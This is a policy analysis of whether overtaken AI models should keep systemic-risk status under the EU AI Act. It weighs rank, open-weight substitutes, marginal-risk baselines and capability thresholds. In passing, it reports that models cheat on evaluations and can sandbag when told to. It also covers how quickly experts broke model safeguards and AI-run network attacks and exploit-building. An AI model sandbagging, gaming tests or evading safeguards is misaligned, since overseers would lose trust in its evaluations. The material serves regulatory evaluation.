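Every measure so far compares models with one another. Epoch AI notes that the difficulty scores in its index reflect how hard tasks are for AI models, not for people. Ranking first doesn't guarantee competence either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee, including the two at the top of its index.

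Bank regulators have used both relative and fixed scores for years. The Basel Committee, the international body that sets standards for bank supervision, scores the world's largest banks to list those whose failure could damage the global financial system. For each of several indicators, such as size and cross-border business, it divides the bank's amount by the total for a large sample of banks and multiplies the result by 10,000. The bank's score is a weighted average of these results. A bank that scores 130 or more joins the list and has to hold extra capital.

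The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, adopted this method in 2015 and added a second one. The second method replaces one group of indicators with a measure of how much the bank relies on short-term borrowing from other financial firms. It also multiplies the bank's amounts by fixed coefficients instead of dividing them by the current global total. The Federal Reserve derived these coefficients from global totals for 2012 and 2013.

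Suppose a bank has exposures of €2 trillion and, for simplicity, is scored on size alone. The fixed coefficient is 125 points per trillion.

| | The bank | All banks in the sample | Relative score | Fixed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting year | €2 trillion | €80 trillion | 250 | 250 |
| The other banks roughly double in size | €2 trillion | €160 trillion | 125 | 250 |
| Every bank shrinks by a fifth from the starting year | €1.6 trillion | €64 trillion | 250 | 200 |

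In the second row the bank hasn't changed, but its relative score has halved and it has dropped off the list. In the third row the bank has shrunk and its relative score is the same. The Federal Reserve gave this second problem as a reason for fixed coefficients in 2015. Under a relative score, a bank that reduced its footprint might not lower its score if other banks did the same. The Fed also wanted banks to be able to predict their scores, which is difficult under a relative method because the scores depend on competitors and exchange rates.

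The Federal Reserve acknowledged at the time that, with fixed coefficients, banks' scores rise as the banks grow with the economy, even if they become no more dangerous. It committed to re-evaluating the framework periodically. Large US banks have complained about the rising scores for years. Under the 2015 rule, the relative score decides which US banks are on the list, and each listed bank then holds the extra capital required by whichever method gives the higher figure.

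GPT-4 is like the bank in the second row. Its score on Epoch's index has stayed roughly the same, but its distance from the frontier has grown by about 41 points because other models improved. With a ten-point margin, it would have lost its systemic-risk status in September 2024, but with a fixed threshold of 125 on the same index, it would still have that status today. Unlike a bank, which can lower its fixed score by selling businesses, a model keeps the abilities it was trained to have.

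## Measuring how widely the capability has spread

GPT-4 can still do everything it could do in 2023, but so can many other models, and anyone can download some of them for free. If someone who wants help with a cyberattack can get equally good help elsewhere, GPT-4 adds little danger. Its provider could argue that evaluating and securing an old model like this costs money without protecting anyone.

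A model can fall far behind the frontier before its dangerous abilities become widely available elsewhere. The models ahead may be expensive, open only to approved customers or better protected against misuse, which could leave the old model as the easiest source of a dangerous ability. A provider might argue that an ability no longer creates systemic risk once it is widespread. The EU AI Act's wording gives this argument some support, because a danger that dozens of ordinary models also pose is hard to call "specific to" high-impact capabilities. But none of the seven criteria in Annex XIII covers the availability of alternatives.

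### What counts as a substitute

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that an open-weight model adds minimal risk if it merely replicates capabilities already cheap and accessible elsewhere. It also warns that most evaluations do not systematically compare models with the alternatives. A provider that relies on this argument would therefore usually have to make the comparison itself, covering ability in the dangerous field, ease of access and safeguards.

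A model's general ability is a poor guide to its dangerous capabilities. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, examined an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. GLM-5.2 correctly answered 91.4% of a set of graduate-level science questions, against 95.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7%. GLM-5.2 would therefore be a poor substitute for GPT-5.5 in writing exploits, even though it could replace it for science questions.

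Ease of access depends on price, hardware and skill. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on data-centre chips in the cloud. Someone without such chips can rent them or pay a hosting company, but either takes more work than opening a chatbot. An old model in a free consumer app may therefore remain easier for people with little technical skill to use than stronger models available for download.

Safeguards can reverse the result of a capability comparison. If a 2025 model had weak filters and every model of equal or greater ability on the market in 2027 reliably refused to help with weapons, a malicious user would choose the 2025 model even though dozens of others outperformed it. CAISI tested the leading US models with some safeguards switched off, but the public gets versions with those safeguards on. The resulting capability scores therefore overstate what a malicious customer could obtain from these models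 and how well they could replace a less protected one.

The old model's safeguards may also weaken once it loses its systemic-risk status, because its provider would no longer have a duty under the Act to mitigate systemic risk. The Commission should therefore compare the alternatives with the model as it is likely to be after losing that status.

### The lag of open-weight models

Open-weight models are the strongest evidence that a capability has spread, because nobody can take them back. Once a developer publishes the parameters, users can remove the safeguards and run copies on private systems that no one monitors. A closed model is available only as long as its provider offers it.

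In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of three months, or about seven points on its index. For January to May 2026, it put the average at four months, or eight points. The difference is too small to show that the gap is widening.

Four months may also be too short for a particular model. At the frontier's recent pace of 14 to 16 points a year, gaining eight points takes six or seven months. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out almost six months after GPT-5 and scored about two points below it. In April 2026, more than eight months after GPT-5's launch, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 against GPT-5's 150.

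GPT-5 also fell ten points behind the leading model in April 2026. For GPT-5, a ten-point margin and a test for open-weight substitutes would therefore have given about the same date, at least for general ability. GPT-4 is an easier case because OpenAI's own open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, scored about 15 points higher, and Epoch's uncertainty ranges for the two do not overlap.

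Cybersecurity has better evidence than any other dangerous field. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models 70 short tasks for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The tasks had four levels of difficulty, from those suited to people with a general technical background to those suited to experts with more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, launched in June 2026, did about as well at every level as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek-V4-Pro matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

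AISI also ran the models on simulated corporate networks, where they had to plan and carry out a whole attack. Attacking one network requires 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was already behind the cyber frontier seven months earlier. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. Through most of 2025, AISI had found a lag of six to ten months in its internal tests.

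| Who measured | Field | Open-weight model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | Average of the best | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Average of the best | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 4 to 5 months |
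| AISI, mid-2026 | Simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

Public benchmarks may overstate how capable open-weight models are. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones, and its results suggest that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Part of that difference may come from hosting companies that run the open models badly. However, CAISI found a similar pattern. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, but the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a private CAISI software benchmark.

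None of these lags can replace a test of the relevant capability. AISI warns readers not to draw conclusions about other capabilities from its cyber results, and it does not treat past lags as a prediction that open-weight models will soon match the sharp jump in cyber ability it saw in two closed models in April 2026. The evidence on biology is much thinner. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the nonprofit SaferAI put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind two leading US models on biology and cyber tasks. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than US models, but it did not check whether the answers were accurate. A provider asking for release from systemic-risk status could not use a model's willingness to answer as proof that it is a capable substitute.

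### Why a fixed capability gets cheaper

A capability that is available to anyone may still cost too much for most people to use. AISI compared prices on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro, launched five months later, cost $0.28, about a forty-fifth as much. AISI used the developers' advertised prices, which reflect each company's choice of profit or subsidy. Tasks that both models always solve are the easier ones, so the saving on hard tasks could be smaller.

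The cheaper models can already do real damage. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had used security fixes for the Firefox browser to build working one-click attacks on six versions of it, for roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes, but users had not yet received them. Epoch also found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards matched frontier performance within a year.

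Pilz, Heim and Brown's 2023 paper, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explains why falling costs spread old capabilities without ending the leaders' advantage. Better chips and training methods make it cheaper to train a model to a given level. More developers can then afford to reach that level, which the paper calls the access effect. A developer with a fixed budget can also train a better model than before, which the paper calls the performance effect.

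Suppose a leading company spends €100 million on training and a smaller one spends €25 million, and efficiency then improves fourfold. The smaller company can now train the model that the leader trained before. The leader, if it still spends €100 million, can train a model that would previously have cost €400 million. In this simplified picture, if the leader spends r times as much as the follower and efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, the follower reaches the leader's old level after

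lag in years = log r / log g

If the leader spends four times as much as the follower (r = 4) and efficiency quadruples each year (g = 4), the lag is one year. If efficiency doubles each year instead, the lag is two years. The lag stays constant as long as the spending ratio and the rate of improvement do.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro matched the older GPT-5 with about a seventh of the training compute, according to Epoch's rough estimates, which fits the access effect. Pilz, Heim and Brown conclude that the largest investors will usually meet new dangers first, so it matters most that they test their models and share what they find. This supports moving regulatory effort from overtaken models to new ones. They also urge governments to prepare for dangerous capabilities becoming widely available, since lower cost does not make a capability harmless.

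### Marginal risk and its baselines

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to a stated baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a world without language models as the baseline. Its method breaks a scenario, such as a cyberattack, into steps and estimates the likelihood of each from historical rates, past cases and expert judgement. It then estimates the same quantities assuming AI help, and the increase is the marginal risk.

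The increase should be measured in absolute terms. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), note that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. They also see no agreement on the baseline, which might be no AI at all, the company's own existing models or its competitors' models. For an overtaken model, these baselines give very different answers.

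| Baseline | What the comparison measures | Effect as the model ages |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | What the model adds to search engines, books and human experts | Changes little when better models appear |
| The provider's previous model | What the model added to the company's own range | Usually stays small if each update was small |
| Competitors' models | What the model adds to products already available elsewhere | Shrinks towards zero as others catch up |

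*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) observes that companies do not apply these baselines consistently. It cites Alaga and Chen (2025) for the "boiling frog" objection that if the baseline rises with each new model, total risk can grow a great deal without any single step looking serious.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the yearly chance of a serious attack is 1% without AI. Ten models then come out one after another, each slightly more useful to attackers than the last. The rule allows any model that raises the chance of an attack by no more than 0.15 percentage points above its level with the models already available.

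| Models available | Yearly chance of an attack | Added by the latest model | Added since the world without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | – | – |
| 1 | 1.1% | 0.1 points | 0.1 points |
| 5 | 1.5% | 0.1 points | 0.5 points |
| 10 | 2.0% | 0.1 points | 1.0 point |

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that comparing a new model with existing ones can be informative, but warns that using them as the baseline could lead to exponential growth in overall risk. Every new model could pass such a comparison even as the chance of an attack doubled. The paper specifically recommends that the decision to publish an open-weight model should not depend on a comparison with the developer's previous open-weight model.

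The usual reply is that restricting one provider doesn't reduce the risk if the others continue. Once all ten models are available without safeguards, removing the fifth leaves the chance of an attack at 2%, because attackers will use the tenth. Keeping extra duties on the fifth model's provider would cost money without preventing any attacks.

That is correct only if the other models are already unprotected. If all ten have safeguards that work perfectly, the chance of an attack stays at 1%. If the ninth model then loses its systemic-risk status because the tenth is more capable, and its provider drops its safeguards, the chance rises to 1.9%. The tenth model's safeguards meant that it was never a substitute for anyone who wanted to misuse the ninth. The providers of the first eight models can then truthfully say that theirs add nothing to the risk. The increase comes from the first model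 to become unprotected, whether because it lost its status or because its developer published its parameters.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung worry that if companies count their competitors' expected models in the baseline, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. The Commission has less reason than a company to treat competitors' lax behaviour as fixed, because it can impose the same duties on every provider in the EU market.

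The Commission cannot recall open-weight models that people have already downloaded, so a sensible baseline for lifting a model's systemic-risk status would include them. It would leave out closed models that are safe only because their providers still have systemic-risk duties. The decision would then depend more on what anyone can run at home or on rented chips than on how many stronger products are on sale.

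The argument from substitutes is stronger for misuse than for accidents or loss of control. An attacker needs only one capable tool, so a second of equal quality may add little. Accidents, however, add up across models. If a hospital's software relies on an overtaken model that gives dangerous advice, fifty similar models elsewhere do not make its patients safer. The same is true of the risk that a model might escape its operators' control, and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* notes that such scenarios have no ordinary baseline without AI. Wide availability can therefore weaken the case for keeping the status because of misuse, but it does little to weaken the case based on reach.

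### What the Code of Practice allows

Providers can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025, to help show that they comply with the Act. Under the code's safety and security chapter, a signatory may go ahead with a model only if it has determined that the model's systemic risks are acceptable. A signatory can avoid certain requirements, such as independent evaluation, by showing that its model is at least as safe as a reference model. But the reference model's own risks must be acceptable, and the signatory must know enough about it to make the comparison. A rival's unsafe model would therefore not qualify just because it is already on the market.

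*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's safety policy allows the company to justify deploying a model by how little risk it adds relative to competitors' models. The evaluation marked the company down for this. It also scored every company it assessed below 25% on defining tolerable risk in terms outsiders can verify, so a regulator would find it hard to check a claim of small marginal risk.

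The AI Office discussed such clauses with the Code's signatories on 17 July 2026. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, an account by a civil-society project on digital policy, the AI Office told companies to use them only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. The German trade outlet Digital Magazin dates the AI Office's own report of the meeting to 3 August and describes strict requirements for evidence and procedure. In its reading, a provider cannot lower its standards just by citing competitors, and would have to document which rival model it used for comparison. It also reports that the AI Office has not yet presented a final method for judging whether a competitor's model is less safe.

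These clauses concern a provider that still has the extra duties and wants to go ahead with a risky model. Removing an old model's systemic-risk status would end the duties for that model, so the AI Office's position does not settle the question, though it does suggest that the Commission would want more than a list of stronger competitors. The provider of an overtaken model has a better case than a company launching a new one, because the overtaken model no longer raises the level of risk and the provider can name specific open-weight models that already match it.

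The provider may also have data on real-world use, which gives evidence that no benchmark offers. At the same meeting, the AI Office explained how such data can support risk assessment after a model's launch. The provider of a closed model can count the accounts it bans for attempted cyberattacks or weapons questions, and see whether the number falls after comparable open-weight models appear. A fall would suggest that malicious users have moved elsewhere, though they may only have become better at avoiding detection. If the attempts continue at the same rate, the old model probably still offers malicious users something the alternatives do not, such as convenience.

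## Testing what harm the model can still do

Under an absolute standard, the Commission would test the old model for dangerous abilities and compare the results with a capability threshold, a fixed level of ability at which set safeguards are required. The model would keep its systemic-risk status as long as its ability in a given field was at or above the threshold for that field. Its rank and the availability of substitutes would not matter, since both depend on what other companies have released.

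Under this standard, a model can lose the status earlier than it would under a relative standard, or never lose it. If a model has the status only because of its training compute and falls short of every threshold, there would be no reason to maintain the status, even while the model led every index. A model above a threshold would keep the status for as long as people could use it, however far behind newer models it fell.

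### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends different uses for compute, capability and risk thresholds. Training compute should serve only to identify models that deserve a closer look. Capability thresholds should be the main trigger for safeguards, because capabilities are more closely tied to harm than compute is, and evaluators can test them. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm itself. US aviation guidance, for example, limits failures that would prevent a safe landing to one per billion flight hours. The paper regards risk thresholds as the ideal test in theory, but considers current estimates of AI risk too unreliable to decide cases on their own.

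It therefore recommends using a risk threshold to help set the capability threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that twenty groups a year attempt a certain kind of attack, that each has a 0.01% chance of success without AI, and that society accepts an increase of at most 0.1 percentage points in the yearly chance of a successful attack. Without AI, that yearly chance is about 0.2%. A model that multiplies each group's chance by u adds about 0.2 × (u − 1) percentage points, which reaches 0.1 when u is 1.5. The capability threshold is then the level of ability at which a model makes each group 1.5 times as likely to succeed.

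The number depends on the world as well as on the model. If forty groups made the attempt, a factor of 1.25 would use up the accepted increase. If better defences halved every group's chance, the factor could rise to 2. The risk a model creates can therefore change while its abilities stay the same, and a threshold that made sense in 2025 may be too strict or too lax in 2028. The paper also observed in 2024 that companies setting capability thresholds mostly considered whether harm was possible and not how likely it was, which tends to make thresholds too strict.

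### The levels that developers already use

The large developers have used capability thresholds since 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the original principle as an if-then commitment to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft if a model exceeds a certain capability. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets a High level for models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and a Critical level for models that could open up new ones. OpenAI requires safeguards for any covered system that reaches High.

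OpenAI rates a model High for biological and chemical weapons if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance", a definition quoted in AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. The baseline is fixed at unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, so newer chatbots do not affect the result. Anthropic's equivalent, CB-1, covers models that can significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. According to *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, the company judged that the model had probably crossed this threshold. It added filters that check conversations in real time and put the remaining risk of catastrophe at "very low but not negligible".

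Under OpenAI's cyber levels, an older model can keep its rating when a newer one may reach a higher threshold. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its next model. It had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High, and the announcement left GPT-5.6 Sol at that level.

These thresholds would be useful to the Commission, but it could not simply copy them. Words like "meaningful" and "significantly" leave a lot to judgement, and each company decides whether its own model has crossed a threshold. Companies also revise the thresholds. Anthropic has published four versions of its policy since February 2026, and the May version revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. After a revision, an old model could fall below a threshold it used to exceed without anyone having retested it. The Commission would need to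 record which version of a threshold it is using and explain any later change.

### Running the test again

A model's test scores at launch are weak evidence for removing its systemic-risk status years later. Ziosi and colleagues note that a frontier model's capabilities depend on prompting, the tools connected to it and the systems around it, all of which improve after launch. Evaluators should therefore test the version that customers now use, with the best current tools and prompts. They should test it with the filters off to measure what the model can do, and again with them on to measure what a customer can get from it.

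Evaluators also have to decide how long the model may work on each task, measured in tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. A typical test stops after a fixed number of tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* warns that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. If a model had to score below 20% to lose its systemic-risk status, this one would lose it under the shorter test but keep it under the longer one.

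A simple check can reveal whether the test stopped too early. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured how steeply the score was still rising at the end:

g = (score at full budget − score at half budget) / log₁₀ 2

The result, g, is the gain in percentage points for each tenfold increase in tokens. The paper treats scores as having nearly levelled off when g is below one. If a model scores 40% with 25 million tokens and 43% with 50 million, g is about 10 and the model's true limit is higher than 43%. If it scores 40% and then 40.2%, g is about 0.7, and more tokens would add little. The paper acknowledges that a flat curve can still be misleading if the evaluators used poor tools.

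Testing like this is affordable for cyber tasks. AISI spent about $10 a run on average, with a limit of 50 million tokens, so running 70 tasks five times each would cost about $3,500. Testing biological skills with people in a laboratory costs far more.

Measurements can also be too high because models sometimes cheat on tests, so AISI reads through the transcripts. They can be too low if a model sandbags, meaning it deliberately does worse than it can. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, found that some models can sandbag when told to, but AISI had not detected any doing so on their own.

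The Commission should compare the threshold with a range of plausible values for the model's ability. If the whole range is below the threshold, the model should lose its systemic-risk status, and if the whole range is above it, the status should stay. If the threshold falls inside the range, the evaluators need more runs or a better test. The guidelines already put the burden of proof on the provider at notification, and applying the same rule here would keep the status in place if further testing doesn't settle the question.

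### A simulated attack on a corporate network

The 32-step network attack that AISI used to compare open-weight and closed models also shows how an absolute test works. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* adds results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a later version of Mythos Preview. The last column uses a standard calculation to show which true success rates fit the number of successes.

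| Model | Average steps completed | Whole attack completed | Plausible true success rate (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 | 0 to 31% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 22 | 3 of 10 | 7 to 65% |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 3 of 10 | 7 to 65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | – | 6 of 10 | 26 to 88% |

Opus 4.6 can complete as many steps of the attack as it could before Mythos Preview overtook it. Under a relative standard, it has fallen six steps behind the leader. Under an absolute standard, its position depends only on the threshold. If the threshold is an average of 16 steps, Opus 4.6 meets it and will still meet it in 2030. If the threshold is completing the attack, Mythos Preview has met it and Opus 4.6 has not.

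Ten attempts are too few to show that a model is safely below a threshold. Opus 4.6 failed all ten attempts at the attack, but a model that succeeds one time in five would also fail all ten about 11% of the time. To show with 97.5% confidence that the true rate is under 5%, evaluators would need 72 attempts without a success.

The results for older models also depend on how AISI tested them. It gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at most 10 million tokens per attempt, and AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished the attack with a budget below 30 million, so their failure shows little about their limits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had up to 100 million tokens and its performance still levelled off, which McFadyen and colleagues interpret as a real limit on its ability. Its low score is therefore much better evidence than the older models' scores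 for a provider seeking to have a model's systemic-risk status removed.

Completing the attack in this test is easier than causing real harm, because the simulated network has no defenders watching it, the model is not penalised for setting off alarms, and it starts with access to the network. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company systems, but cannot say whether it could break into well-defended ones. A threshold based on this test would mostly reflect the danger to badly protected organisations.

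### Novices in a real laboratory

Biology tests mostly measure what a model knows, which may differ from what a person can do with its help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested what people could do. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked alone on tasks modeled on producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They had 39 four-hour sessions and received no laboratory training beyond safety. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without language models, and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen conversations.

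Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference well within chance. The models often gave participants wrong genetic sequences and materials, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), although this could also be chance. More of them also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked.

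The trial had so few successes that it could easily have missed a real effect. By a rough calculation, if AI had doubled the 6.6% success rate, a trial of this size would have detected it less than half the time. The researchers later pooled all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. It suggested that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes the threshold of 1.5 from the invented example above, so the trial could not show whether these models were above or below it.

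The trial gives some reassurance about older models. Participants could switch between models from three companies, so any one model would probably have helped them no more than all of them together did. A 2024 model with weaker biology skills would probably help a novice less, and the effect's upper limit of about 2.6 makes a tenfold effect on this kind of work unlikely. A provider could reasonably cite the trial as evidence that its model did not make beginners competent in virology within eight weeks.

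The Hong trial could show little about people with training, who might need help with only one difficult step. It also did not test what novices could do with today's tools or with several more months. AISI's evidence is less reassuring. Non-experts who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. AISI's internal studies found that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more did better, though AISI has published few details. The Hong trial found no such link between heavier use and success in its cell-growing task. One likely explanation for the difference is that writing a plan is easier than carrying it out by hand, which would make practical skill the main barrier for now.

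### Better tools and further training

Better software around an old model may make it more capable. AISI compared models' software-engineering scores in a basic set-up with the scores of the best agents that outside developers had built on them. In late 2024 the better set-up raised the average success rate by almost 40%. At least until recently, the newest models in a basic set-up did not match the best agents built on the previous generation. An overtaken model with good tools could therefore outperform a newer model in a basic set-up.

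AISI also spent two weeks improving one leading model's tools and instructions for AISI's own cyber tasks, and the success rate rose by nearly ten percentage points. The improved set-up needed only about 13% of the tokens to match the success rate of an unoptimised one, so an attacker with the same budget could make many more attempts. Falling token prices also allow more attempts.

Further training can change a model. The later version of Mythos Preview completed the network attack in six of ten attempts, up from three for the earlier version. That difference alone could be luck, but the later version also completed a second simulated attack, on industrial control systems, that no model had finished before. An improved version is still legally the same model, so a test of the launch version would miss the change.

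These gains have limits. AISI found that newer models benefit much more from extra tokens than older ones, and in mathematics tests by McFadyen and colleagues, older models levelled off earlier. The advantage of elaborate tools has also been shrinking in AISI's software-engineering comparison, though AISI is not sure why. A careful retest of a model from 2024 or early 2025 will probably find somewhat more ability than the launch tests did, but not enough to put it in a different class of danger.

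By the time newer models overtake today's leading ones, launch scores could understate the older models' abilities by far more than they did for GPT-4. According to AISI, models began around November 2025 to make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. One recent model could handle cyber tasks that take an expert about 40 minutes when given 2.5 million tokens, and tasks that take about four hours when given 50 million.

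A newer model can also score better on average but worse on particular tasks. AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the test set. An overtaken model may therefore still be better than its replacement at something dangerous, which is another reason to test dangerous abilities directly.

### Safeguards that fall behind

A model's abilities matter less to an attacker who cannot get past its safeguards. AISI tested the safeguards of two leading systems released six months apart, looking for a general method that would make each system answer biological questions it should refuse. An expert needed about ten minutes to do this with the earlier system, using a weakness that was already public, but had to develop a new method for the later one, which took over seven hours, about 40 times as long.

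AISI compared two different systems rather than following one over time, so the comparison does not prove that safeguards weaken with age. AISI found that the strength of safeguards depended mostly on how much effort a company had put into them. More capable models were hardly any harder to break into than weaker ones, and capability explained about 10% of the variation. Some very recent systems could still be broken into with simple, well-known methods, while others took specialists many hours.

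A provider is likely to put less effort into defending a model once newer ones overtake it. Published attack methods stay public, while an old model's defences improve only if its provider keeps working on them. A company may understandably put its best safety staff on the model it launched last month. A provider can easily fix this for a closed model by putting newer filters in front of it, but it can't do the same for open-weight copies that users have already downloaded.

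AISI found a working attack for every system it tested, so a test should measure how much time and skill an attack takes. The Commission could ask outside experts to try to break the old model's safeguards, record how long they need, and compare that with the time for the same provider's newest model. If the old model takes ten minutes to break and the new one takes seven hours, the provider can improve the old model's safeguards with little effort, and should do so before asking for the old model to lose its systemic-risk status.

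A model can also become less dangerous with age because defenders have had time to prepare. AISI calls the period between a dangerous ability first appearing and its spread to malicious users an "adaptation buffer". If hospitals and companies used this time to fix their systems, an old model that exploits weaknesses from 2025 could do less harm in 2028. This works only where defenders acted, and for cyberattacks it favours organisations that can afford to keep their systems up to date.

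### Reach after a successor arrives

How much harm a model does also depends on how many people use it. Suppose an old model has 30 million users and harms one in a million of them in a year, while a newer one has a million users and harms ten in a million. The old model harms 30 people that year and the new one harms 10, although the new one is ten times as dangerous per user.

Users do not always switch when a better model arrives. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and replaced it with the stronger GPT-5 as ChatGPT's standard model in August 2025. Many users objected, often because they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style, and within days OpenAI gave paying customers access to it again. Businesses also have reasons to stay with an older model, such as software that they have tested with it and don't want to test again.

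Capability thresholds would mostly miss the harms that come from wide use. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, while OpenAI deals with persuasion through other policies. But over a third of UK citizens have used AI for emotional support or social contact, according to AISI, and a widely used old model could be below every weapons and cyber threshold and still give many distressed people bad advice.

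An absolute standard therefore needs a separate measure of reach, which is already one of the criteria in Annex XIII. GPT-4o's return to ChatGPT shows that people wanted it, but not how many kept using it or what they used it for. A provider that wants its model released from systemic-risk status could supply monthly figures for users and business customers in the EU, along with the main uses and any serious incidents. For a closed model, reach is also the easiest of these quantities to reduce, because the provider can move customers to a newer model or end access.

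## Deciding which standard should govern

Relative and absolute standards give the same result for a model that is far behind the frontier and below every capability threshold. They differ on an overtaken model that can still do something dangerous. Such a model would lose its systemic-risk status, and the extra duties that come with it, under a relative standard but not under an absolute one.

### The case for rank

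The most direct argument for a relative standard is that the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparing models with one another. The UK government defined frontier AI similarly. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* notes that the government's 2023 definition referred to "today's most advanced models" and that its 2024 version dropped "today's", which implies that the set of frontier models changes as models improve.

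The wording also limits the Commission's use of an absolute standard. A model classified through the compute presumption has the status because of its high-impact capabilities, so its absolute level of danger alone would be a weak legal ground for keeping it in the class. The Commission could instead designate an old model for its impact if it remains widely used or dangerous, but it would have to justify each designation individually.

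A fixed standard also covers more developers as training gets cheaper. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of GPT-3, which cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in compute to train in 2020. Two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, and by 2024 an estimated 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more compute than GPT-3. Controls set at a fixed level of capability would eventually reach small firms and perhaps individuals, which Bernardi and colleagues consider impractical and undesirable. They think controls based on relative performance may remain more feasible.

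In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner similarly separates frontier targets from fixed-capability targets. A government that wants to follow the most advanced AI can watch the few companies with enormous computing clusters. But to keep everyone below a fixed level of ability, it has to watch more people every year, because a task that needs a world-class cluster today may run on a laptop's gaming chip a couple of years later. Toner compares this to a world in which bomb-makers needed less uranium each year, until anyone with a large plot of land came under scrutiny.

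This argument works better against a fixed threshold for entering the class than against one for leaving it. An exit rule applies only to models that already have the status, and few companies train those. Suppose 15 models a year gain the status. If each loses it after eight months, the AI Office supervises about ten at a time. If a third are above a fixed threshold and keep the status for five years, while the rest leave at once, the AI Office supervises about 25, which is more work but not unmanageable.

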